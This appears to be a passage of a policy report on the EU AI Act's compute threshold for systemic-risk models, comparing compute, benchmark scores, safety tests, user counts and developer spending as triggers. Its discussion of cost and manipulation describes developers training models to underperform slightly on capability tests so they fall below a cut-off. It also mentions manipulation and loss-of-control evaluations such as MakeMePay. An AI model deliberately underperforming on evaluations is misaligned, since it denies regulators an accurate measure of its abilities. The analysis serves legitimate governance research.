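*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a way to use such evidence to set a compute limit, as part of a global system that could halt dangerous training runs. An expert panel would meet regularly, run a broad set of capability tests, and adjust the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. Under the EU Act, the same method would lower the threshold whenever a smaller training run matched an earlier model, even in a year when the largest run had grown fivefold.

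## The case for keeping 10^25 or lowering it

In 2023, Philipp Hacker asked the Commission to set the threshold at 10^24, and lowering it whenever training became more efficient would move it in that direction. Few others in the EU debate have called for a lower threshold since. More people oppose changes to the Act in general, and some of their reasons also support keeping the threshold at 10^25.

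Civil-society groups warned in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (July 2025) that even "targeted changes" to the EU's digital rules could undermine legal certainty. They wanted the Commission to enforce the Act instead of reopening it. Changing the threshold by delegated act would not reopen the Act, but it could still undermine legal certainty.

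Eight of the Act's negotiators, including the Parliament's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, wrote to Commission Vice-President Virkkunen in March 2025. They called the rules on which models belong in the systemic-risk class "clear" and did not ask for a different threshold (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). They objected that the draft Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties for general-purpose models, made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional.

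People concerned about safety do not always defend 10^25. Independent experts who helped draft the risk-related parts of the Code asked for a higher threshold that July, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). In the 2025 consultation on the Commission's guidelines, the software industry group BSA (2025) objected to "rigid compute-based thresholds", which would apply to any number.

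### The cost of a mistake in each direction

The strongest reason to keep 10^25 is that missing a dangerous model would be worse than covering a harmless one. If the presumption covers a harmless model, its provider spends money on evaluations and security, and can try to rebut the classification. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, its provider avoids the extra duties until the Commission notices the model, and the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan.

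Others besides the Scientific Panel can alert the Commission to problems. The EU AI Act Newsletter points out that national market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to enforce the rules, and that companies building on a model can complain about its provider. But most of them would learn about a problem only after the model was in use.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that the duties cost €5 million per model and would prevent €5 billion of harm from a dangerous one. Covering a group of models would then be worthwhile if more than one in a thousand was dangerous. Nobody knows the true proportion, but someone could accept that most models just above 10^25 are harmless and still oppose exempting them from the duties for this reason.

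The rebuttal procedure offers less relief than this argument implies. Erben and colleagues note that a provider would struggle to show that a model is safe before training it, when the notification may already be due. The provider could compare the planned design with existing models and eventually get a mistaken classification corrected, but it might have to pay for evaluators and stronger security before knowing whether the Commission would accept the comparison.

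The same reasoning can justify thresholds far below 10^25. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval and monitoring. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, so governments should leave a wide safety margin.

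MIRI's figure does not transfer easily to the AI Act. Its proposed treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a system that people could not contain, whereas the Act's threshold determines who must evaluate models and report incidents. The Act's lighter duties make a low threshold easier to tolerate. But MIRI also believes that current frontier models do not yet pose the danger it is worried about, so its proposal is not evidence that models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk today.

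### Better models for the same compute

*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) observed that the 10^25 threshold covered all the frontier models of the time. A threshold of 10^26 would not cover all frontier models now. Anthropic has disclosed that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less compute than that.

The gap could widen. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer in 2027 could match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2025 with:

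10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 because the 10^25 FLOP models of 2025 seemed harmless, it would also lift the presumption of systemic risk from new models that were about as capable as the largest ones of 2025 but trained with less compute. Erben and colleagues' view that earlier generations are probably safe has little bearing on these new models.

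Predictability is a stronger argument against lowering the threshold to 10^24 than against raising it to 10^26. An increase can waste what a developer has spent on compliance, but it cannot put the developer in breach. A cut could impose obligations on a company that had planned its training run to stay below the threshold and had no evaluation team.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that revisable thresholds give companies only procedural predictability, since they know how the number may change but not what it will be. But he also criticizes 10^25 itself. He thinks the figure doesn't indicate which risks the law is trying to prevent, and points out that a model below it could still pose a systemic risk if somebody built it into critical infrastructure. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 would make it easier for companies to plan but would not fix this problem.

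### The frontier or a fixed level of danger

Much of this dispute depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators want to learn "what is coming down the pipeline" or to cover every model with a particular level of ability. The first aim favors raising the threshold over time, while the second favors lowering it.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first aim. Carey calls the definition recursive because it depends on what the best models can do at the time. A model can stop meeting it without changing, because competitors release better ones.

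The definition of systemic risk gives some support for keeping the threshold at 10^25 or lowering it. As Out-Law quotes it, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". A model does not have to be among the world's best to cause such harm. Benifei and colleagues also stress that the Act exists to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy.

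The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes this argument furthest in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). She rejects the "bad assumption" that only a small number of models will pose systemic risks, because she expects AI to become less energy-intensive and more decentralised. She also objects to adjusting the rules to the size of the provider and argues that the scale of the harm is what matters. If she is right, there is no reason to expect the dangerous models to fit within a class of 10 to 20.

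But the Act does not let regulators look at harm alone, because a systemic risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are judged against the most advanced models. On the most natural reading, the systemic-risk class exists because of potential harm, but whether the presumption should cover a model depends on how it compares with the most advanced ones. The Commission has more discretion when it designates a model, because it may consider the model's impact as well as its capabilities.

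A threshold tied to a fixed level of ability would also fall quickly. If the Commission had started from 10^25 at the end of 2023 and lowered the threshold in line with the threefold yearly gain, it would be about 3.7 × 10^23 by the end of 2026. By early 2028 it would reach 10^23, the training compute that the Commission's guidelines use as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Nearly every general-purpose model would then be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the two-tier system would have little purpose.

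That calculation also treats the ability of the leading models of 2023 as the point at which danger begins, which the legislators never established. A supporter of a fixed danger level could choose a higher one, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. That level would be easier to defend, but regulators would have to test models to find out how much compute it takes to reach it.

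The least capable models above 10^25 FLOP improve each year but fall further behind the best models. Keeping the threshold there therefore ties it to neither a fixed level of capability nor a fixed distance from the best models. It is a compromise between those two aims, and it serves both less well over time.

### Whether old abilities become safer

Older models may become less dangerous as defences improve, which Erben and colleagues call societal adaptation. This is also a reason not to hold the level of danger fixed. If adaptation happens reliably, regulators can stop worrying about older models and raise the threshold.

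Computer security is probably the most favourable case. A model that can find a certain kind of software flaw is less useful to an attacker once companies have used similar models to find and fix those flaws. But the fixes protect only organisations that install them, and hospitals or small public bodies with old equipment may stay exposed for years.

Adaptation is slower in biology, where a defence may require a new vaccine or better disease surveillance. It may not happen at all for some harms that Benifei and colleagues list, such as discrimination. If employers use a biased model to sort job applications, releasing a better model does not help the applicants the biased one rejects. The harm could grow if the older model became cheaper and more employers used it.

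An old model can also become more capable after its release. Erben and colleagues describe a possible future where developers stop training larger models from scratch and instead improve existing ones with additional training that uses relatively little compute. If a developer did this to a 2024 model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the total might barely rise, so the improved model would remain above the current threshold but well below 10^26. People can also combine an old model with newer tools, which may make it more useful to an attacker than it was on release.

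Societal adaptation may justify relaxing the rules for particular abilities, but it is weak evidence that every older model is safe. The AI Office could test for adaptation one risk at a time rather than rely on a model's age. For cyberattacks, it could run an older model against systems with current defences and measure how often the model still succeeds. A sharp fall in the success rate would support raising the threshold.

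### ESM3, a dangerous model that compute may never identify

The most detailed argument for extending the class to a smaller model concerns biology. ESM3 is a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. A user supplies some information about a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which lets researchers design new proteins. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The larger ones, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the company's online service, which has safety filters.

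In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. Help with only some steps can matter because an attacker has to complete them all. In an invented example where each step independently has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. Raising the chance to 70% for four of the steps would increase that to 3%.

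These ratings are uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues based them on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments. They acknowledge that their chain of steps simplifies obstacles such as obtaining materials and laboratory access, and they cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

Even if the danger is real, a lower threshold would be a poor way to address it. Qureshi and colleagues put the training compute of the smallest version at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. That does not fit their other figures for it, 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens:

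6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The published figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The same formula gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for one pass through the data, so a little more than two passes would reach the published figure. The downloadable version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, is probably so small that the Commission would have to lower the threshold more than 1,500-fold to cover it.

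The largest version of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, would just exceed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but the presumption still would not apply to it if the Commission followed its own guidelines. The presumption covers only general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a model usually counts as one if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

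Qureshi and colleagues therefore consider designation the easiest short-term remedy. The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could decide that ESM3 is general enough because it performs many tasks within biology. It could then rely on Annex XIII to designate the model, since the annex lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to revise the guidelines as well, so that the same obstacle did not arise for other biological models.

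To use this route, the Commission would have to show that a model that can't hold a conversation has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A court might find that argument unconvincing. Designation would also come too late for copies of the small version that people have already downloaded, although it could affect how the company releases its successors. Qureshi and colleagues suggest two alternatives that don't depend on the compute threshold: amending the Act so that the Commission could designate models that are not general-purpose, or adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

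### When a cut would make sense

Lowering the threshold would matter more for efficient language models. MIRI puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and calls both near-frontier. A threshold of 10^24 would cover both automatically. The Commission could instead designate them individually, which would require a separate decision for each but wouldn't affect other models of similar size. Out-Law thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a popular model like DeepSeek's, whether or not it reached the threshold.

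Lowering the threshold would affect many more models than those two. Carey reports that 63 models had reached 10^24 FLOP by December 2024, while about 25 exceeded 10^25 in 2025. Erben and colleagues therefore regard a cut as a last resort, because it would also bring in older models that used more compute to achieve less.

A cutoff date might solve the problem of old models. Erben and colleagues mention that a lower threshold might need a condition based on a model's development date, although they warn that this would complicate the rules. MIRI's treaty would similarly let people keep using models that existed before it took effect. The Commission could try to write a date into a delegated act so that, for example, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP applied only to models released from 2028.

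The new models would be harder to deal with. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, which many start-ups and some research institutes can afford. Most of their models would be far from the frontier, and a date condition would not exclude them. Lowering the threshold would become reasonable only if so many models below 10^25 FLOP matched the leading ones that the Commission could no longer designate them individually, and if these made up a large share of the models the lower threshold would cover.

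## The case for capability tests and other measures

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover dozens of ordinary models in order to include a few strong ones such as DeepSeek-R1. A regulator who could measure ability directly could include the strong models without the ordinary ones. Three of the studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 propose supplementing training compute with a score for general capability, tests for harmful behaviour and a count of users. Other proposals would regulate the companies that spend the most on AI development, whatever the size of their individual models.

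Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, argue that a simple proxy leads companies and officials to work out whether a model crosses the threshold, and some companies to work on staying just below it, instead of finding out how risky the model is. They want the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though the three wrote in a personal capacity. In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body develop a capability-based definition of frontier models that changes over time.

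### What Annex XIII already covers

The Act itself contains a list of alternatives to compute. When the Commission considers designating a model, it must take into account seven criteria, set out in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* and other reproductions of the text:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the data set
- (c) training compute, which the Commission may also infer from the cost, duration or energy use of training
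- (d) the types of input and output, such as text
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach
- (g) the number of registered end-users

Only criterion (f) has a numerical threshold. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once it reaches 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reaching the threshold settles only that criterion, and the annex doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission has to form an overall judgment about designation.

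The capability score and the safety tests would make criterion (e) more specific, and the user count would do the same for (f) and (g). No criterion concerns the developer's size, revenue or total research spending, so a rule based on those would need new legislation.

### How several benchmarks become one score

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining a model's results on several benchmarks into one number, and suggests six. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, and MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems in a mathematics collection. HumanEval has short programming tasks. SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine-learning projects. The paper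 demonstrates the method on 33 models, using the first four benchmarks.

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main way in which the members of a group differ. Imagine each model as a point on a chart with one axis for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The method finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that line is its capability score. The procedure has five steps:

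1. The regulator collects the benchmark results of many models, both weak and strong.
2. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average result and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary. This puts all the benchmarks on the same scale.
3. Principal component analysis gives each benchmark a weight.
4. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results.
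5. The regulator chooses a reference model that it considers only just advanced enough, and that model's score becomes the cut-off.

In an example with invented scores, the regulator's collection consists of models A to D. They average 50% on a science test, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 60% on a coding test, with a standard deviation of 10 points. When there are only two benchmarks and their results rise together, the method always gives each a weight of 0.707.

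| Invented model | Science | Coding | Rescaled science | Rescaled coding | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 46% | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.98 |
| B | 46% | 58% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.28 |
| C (reference) | 54% | 74% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.13 |
| D | 78% | 62% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.13 |
| E (new) | 70% | 68% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.27 |
| F (new) | 86% | 54% | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.85 |

Model C's score is 0.707 × (0.2 + 1.4), or 1.13, which becomes the cut-off. Of the two new models, E does fairly well on both tests and scores above the cut-off. F has the best science result of all, but its weak coding leaves it below the cut-off. Any average can hide a strong result in this way, which would be a problem if F's skill in science made it dangerous.

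With real results, expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, Hobbhahn and colleagues obtained a formula that multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The weights are:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

The four weights are almost equal on a common scale, so a plain average would rank the models in much the same way. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version of this average as a simpler alternative. They used GPT-4o as the reference model for illustration, which put the cut-off at 0.99. The statistics can rank models but can't determine where the cut-off should be, so the enforcement authority would choose the actual reference on legal, policy and risk grounds.

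The table compares this cut-off with the existing threshold for five models fairly close to one or the other. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except for DeepSeek-V3's, which comes from the usual formula.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Above 10^25 FLOP? | At or above the GPT-4o cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | No | Yes |
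| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 (November 2024 version) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.94 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |

The two tests give different results for every model except GPT-4o, which set the cut-off. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B but scored far higher. This is good evidence that by early 2025 compute was a poor way to rank models from different developers, at least around the threshold.

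The capability score also has problems near the cut-off. Mistral Large 2 fell below it but would have been above it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond. The underlying data are also rough, and Hobbhahn and colleagues call them a proof of concept with known failures. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of the time, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview. That figure is hardly credible, and it may be one of the few missing scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated statistically.

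The ranking stayed fairly stable when the inputs changed. When any one benchmark was removed, about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order. But the score captures only 69% of the variation in the models' results.

### Cost and manipulation

The tests are cheap by the standards of AI regulation. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. At those limits, all six tests would cost $6,000 and take 18 working days. Weak models would need fewer tests, because any model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would stop there. Those that passed would next have to reach 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. In their data, the first step alone would have excluded 19 of the 33 models. One of the 19 was DeepSeek-R1, a leading model that would have been excused from further testing because of a faulty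 test run.

Cutting costs also makes the results less precise. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would use only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-verified. A model that can solve half of all such tasks would usually score between 36% and 64% on a random sample of 50.

A developer whose model scores just above the cut-off has a reason to lower the score slightly. Qwen2.5-72B would have fallen below the cut-off by losing less than four percentage points on GPQA-diamond. The developer could train the model to fail some questions, or run the test in a way that does not bring out its full ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose to prohibit training on the test questions, allow hidden test sets and use the authority's result if it is much higher than the developer's under the same method. They also expect developers to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. That probably deters a large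 drop, but few customers would notice a drop of three or four points.

### How quickly the benchmarks age

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that it no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that MMLU-Pro was approaching this point and that HumanEval had plausibly reached it by May 2025, months before the Joint Research Centre published their study.

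Scores on the MATH-level-5 and GPQA-diamond benchmarks were rising quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 48% on MATH-level-5 and 44% on GPQA-diamond. Its o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 95% and 66%.

The formula's maximum score, for perfect results on all four benchmarks, is 4.90. GPT-4o scored 0.99 and o3-mini 3.11, so in eight months OpenAI covered more than half the distance from GPT-4o's score to the maximum. At the same pace, a model would have reached the maximum in about August 2025. Progress normally slows near the top, partly because some questions have wrong answer keys. Even so, the leading models of December 2026 are several generations newer than o3-mini, and these four benchmarks can almost certainly no longer distinguish between them.

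A saturated benchmark can still show whether a new model is better than GPT-4o. That is enough if the regulator wants to cover every model above a fixed level of ability. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the tests have to distinguish between those models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend updating the benchmarks, the cut-off and the test instructions every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the top three models scored within one percentage point of the maximum. HumanEval would not have been dropped under this rule, because the top three models in their data scored 97%, 95% and 94%. Yet they doubted that it still distinguished frontier models. A regulator could assume a lower maximum to allow for faulty questions, but a provider could dispute that choice.

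The cut-off would also move quickly. By July 2025, five months after the demonstration, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. In their data, using o1-preview as the reference would have reduced the number of models at or above the cut-off from nine to two.

Frequent updates to the benchmarks make the law less predictable. Each new set would produce new weights and averages, so the same model's score could change. If the Commission fixed the benchmarks by delegated act, each set would need replacing before it took effect. The Commission could issue guidelines faster, but they would not be binding.

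### Adding tests for harmful behaviour

A capability score does not reliably show whether a model will help somebody build a weapon, since a lower-scoring model might help when a higher-scoring one does not. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a dual trigger that combines capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour.

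All general-purpose models would first undergo the inexpensive capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated conversations with users. A model with a low score and no warning signs would generally need no further testing. The rest would undergo detailed tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis would also undergo detailed tests, whatever its score.

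Vanschoren is unclear on whether a model would have to fail both kinds of test to enter the class, or just one. If both were required, the class would shrink, because a highly capable model that behaved well would stay out. This would conflict with Article 51, under which high-impact capabilities are enough by themselves. If failing either were enough, the class would grow, and the Commission would have to designate the additional models one by one.

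Requiring both also creates a practical problem. A model may do well on a safety benchmark because its provider has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. If that result took the model out of the class, the provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to keep those safeguards working. Safety benchmarks are therefore better suited to adding models to the class, or to deciding what their providers must do, than to removing them.

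Vanschoren considers the tests for cybersecurity quite mature but those for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, a manipulation test, one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money, which may reveal little about how well it would persuade a person. A survey found 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover very narrow topics, and some use unreliable questions written by AI models. AI Luminate, a broader benchmark, covers 12 types of hazard, and many models give unsafe answers on it more than 10% of the time.

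Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise a different objection, that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brings them under regulation. This matters because governments still learn much of what they know about dangerous capabilities from the companies' own research. Requiring every developer above some other kind of threshold to run the same tests would remove most of this incentive.

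### Counting users

Some risks depend less on what a model can do than on how many people use it. A chatbot that slants its answers about an election will probably not affect the result if a thousand people use it, but it could influence public opinion if millions do. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give political bias, racial and gender stereotypes, misinformation and a tilt towards American culture as examples. They consider such harms less severe than the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but almost certain to be happening already. Less advanced models can cause these harms too.

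They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Somebody who reads an article written by an AI does not count, since otherwise nearly every internet user would. Each month, companies that offer access to a model would report three figures:

- registered users of an app or website who sent the model more than a set number of requests
- internet addresses that did the same on services without registration
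- customers who used the model through an API, the connection that lets other software call it

The third figure can be misleading, because one API customer may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require the app's operator to report its users too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's own chatbot has 3 million registered users in the EU. Its API has 2,000 customers, one of which runs a writing app with 1.5 million users. The total is 4,502,000. Without the writing app's report, it would be 3,002,000, a third lower. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to have a negligible effect.

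They expect that only companies with at least thousands of users would have to report, which would still mean hundreds of companies. Reach would start to affect a model's classification at perhaps millions of users. Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 business users is much lower, although a single business user may serve many people.

Large companies mostly track their user numbers already, so counting users would take little extra work. But the count would be available only after a model's release. A company might also divide its users among several versions of a model to keep each below the limit, so the Commission would need a rule for combining users across versions. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports.

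The larger legal difficulty is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, while Röttger and colleagues focus on harms that any widely used model can cause. Recital 111 supports their approach, because it treats a significant impact on the internal market due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But recitals are not binding, so a designation based only on user numbers would be vulnerable in court. User numbers are safer as a supporting reason for designating a model that is also fairly capable.

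Putting a popular model in the class would not necessarily address these harms either. Röttger and colleagues found that the third draft of the Code of Practice treated bias as a secondary concern. Some of the duties, such as protecting the model against theft, do not address bias at all.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, would apply the rules to companies. Their illustrative wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think lawmakers would have to change this figure less often than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the models.

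They support their proposal with examples of risks that do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or employ somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with too little compute to be covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes duties of this kind for the United States. The government would examine each covered developer's safety practices, and the developer would file confidential quarterly reports on how far it had automated AI research.

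A $1 billion spending trigger would suit France and Germany in one respect, because it would probably exclude most European start-ups while keeping OpenAI and Google responsible for all their models, including small ones. But it could miss a company that builds a leading model cheaply, as DeepSeek said it had done. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, and they have no good answer for how to regulate those developers.

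A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. To keep developers from leaving out large parts of their work, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all spending on a project except the cost of work done only to reduce risks to society and the cost of producing open resources that already existed. It also recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute.

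Revenue is another option, and California and New York already use it alongside compute for their heaviest duties. Revenue is easy to verify, but a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it has many customers. Röttger and colleagues reject revenue as a measure of reach because a small company can serve a great many users.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid that covers a company if it has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, possibly with a minimum level of spending as a second condition. This would be a smaller step for the EU, but the Act's systemic-risk duties attach to models, so the Parliament and the Council would still have to amend the Act.

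### Compute as a first filter

The table compares the main options.

| Measure | Known before training? | Cost of measuring | Main way to manipulate it | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Very low | Leave operations out of the count | High, except near the threshold |
| Capability score | No | Low | Underperform slightly | Moderate, falling with each update |
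| Safety benchmarks | No | High for detailed tests | Train the model on similar questions | Low, because few standards exist |
| User count | No | Low for large companies | Split users among versions | Moderate, because numbers change monthly |
| Developer's spending | Yes, from budgets | Low | Split spending among subsidiaries | High for the largest companies |

Only compute and spending are available before training, and of these only compute gives information about a particular model. This is the main reason Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler want to keep using it. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), they argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter and then test the models it catches. The tests would help decide which safeguards a provider must adopt. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) likewise treats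 a threshold as a means to an end, and calls for a procedure to update it.

Heim and Koessler doubt that capability tests could do the initial screening of models. Testers can show that a model has an ability but can rarely prove that it lacks one, and slightly rewording a question can greatly change the result. Researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. Outsiders also find test results harder to verify than compute, because they may have to repeat the tests.

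These are strong arguments for keeping some compute threshold, but they do not show that 10^25 FLOP is the right one. A filter can be set low if it places little burden on the providers whose models it catches. At Hobbhahn and colleagues' cost limits, running all six benchmarks on the 63 models that Carey counted at 10^24 FLOP or more would have cost at most $378,000, and many of the models would have dropped out after the first test. A filter at 10^24 FLOP would have caught DeepSeek-V3 without imposing the full duties on dozens of weaker models.

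Crossing the Act's threshold currently brings all the systemic-risk duties at once. Heim and Koessler think precautionary duties based on compute are acceptable if regulators can remove them once they prove unnecessary. The Commission could move towards this by publishing which test results it would accept as evidence in a rebuttal. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then notify the Commission before training, test the model afterwards and apply to be released from the duties if it scored well below the cut-off.

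Guidelines could make such applications easier to prepare and judge, but exemptions would remain exceptional. Guidelines would also do nothing about strong models below the threshold. A lower threshold that triggered only testing would solve both problems, but the Parliament and the Council would probably have to legislate to separate the presumption from the duties that now follow from it.

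## How far algorithmic efficiency and distillation weaken the measure

A compute threshold can stand in for capability only if a given number of operations produces roughly the same capability for any developer at any time. This assumption can fail badly, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B with far less compute. The main factual question behind the rival proposals is how often this happens and how fast the gaps grow.

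Algorithmic efficiency refers to how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a level that used to take 10^25, efficiency has risen tenfold. The usual estimates of efficiency gains include those from better training data as well as better algorithms.

### Estimates from existing models

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months. This is a 2.8-fold fall each year, which later researchers usually round to threefold. The 95% confidence interval for the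 halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an annual fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

The method assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. If those with the most compute also have the best methods, the calculation can attribute the effect of one to the other. Anson Ho, the lead author, discussed this problem in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A critic had calculated that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, which Ho called potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The 2024 estimate also leaves out post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

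Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, and assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in size but not in method, and found enough data for only three families of Llama models, 12 models in all. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute was:

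e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends almost entirely on k. Using only the first Llama family gives a fivefold saving, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress without the formula. For each of several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, then measured how fast the minimum compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

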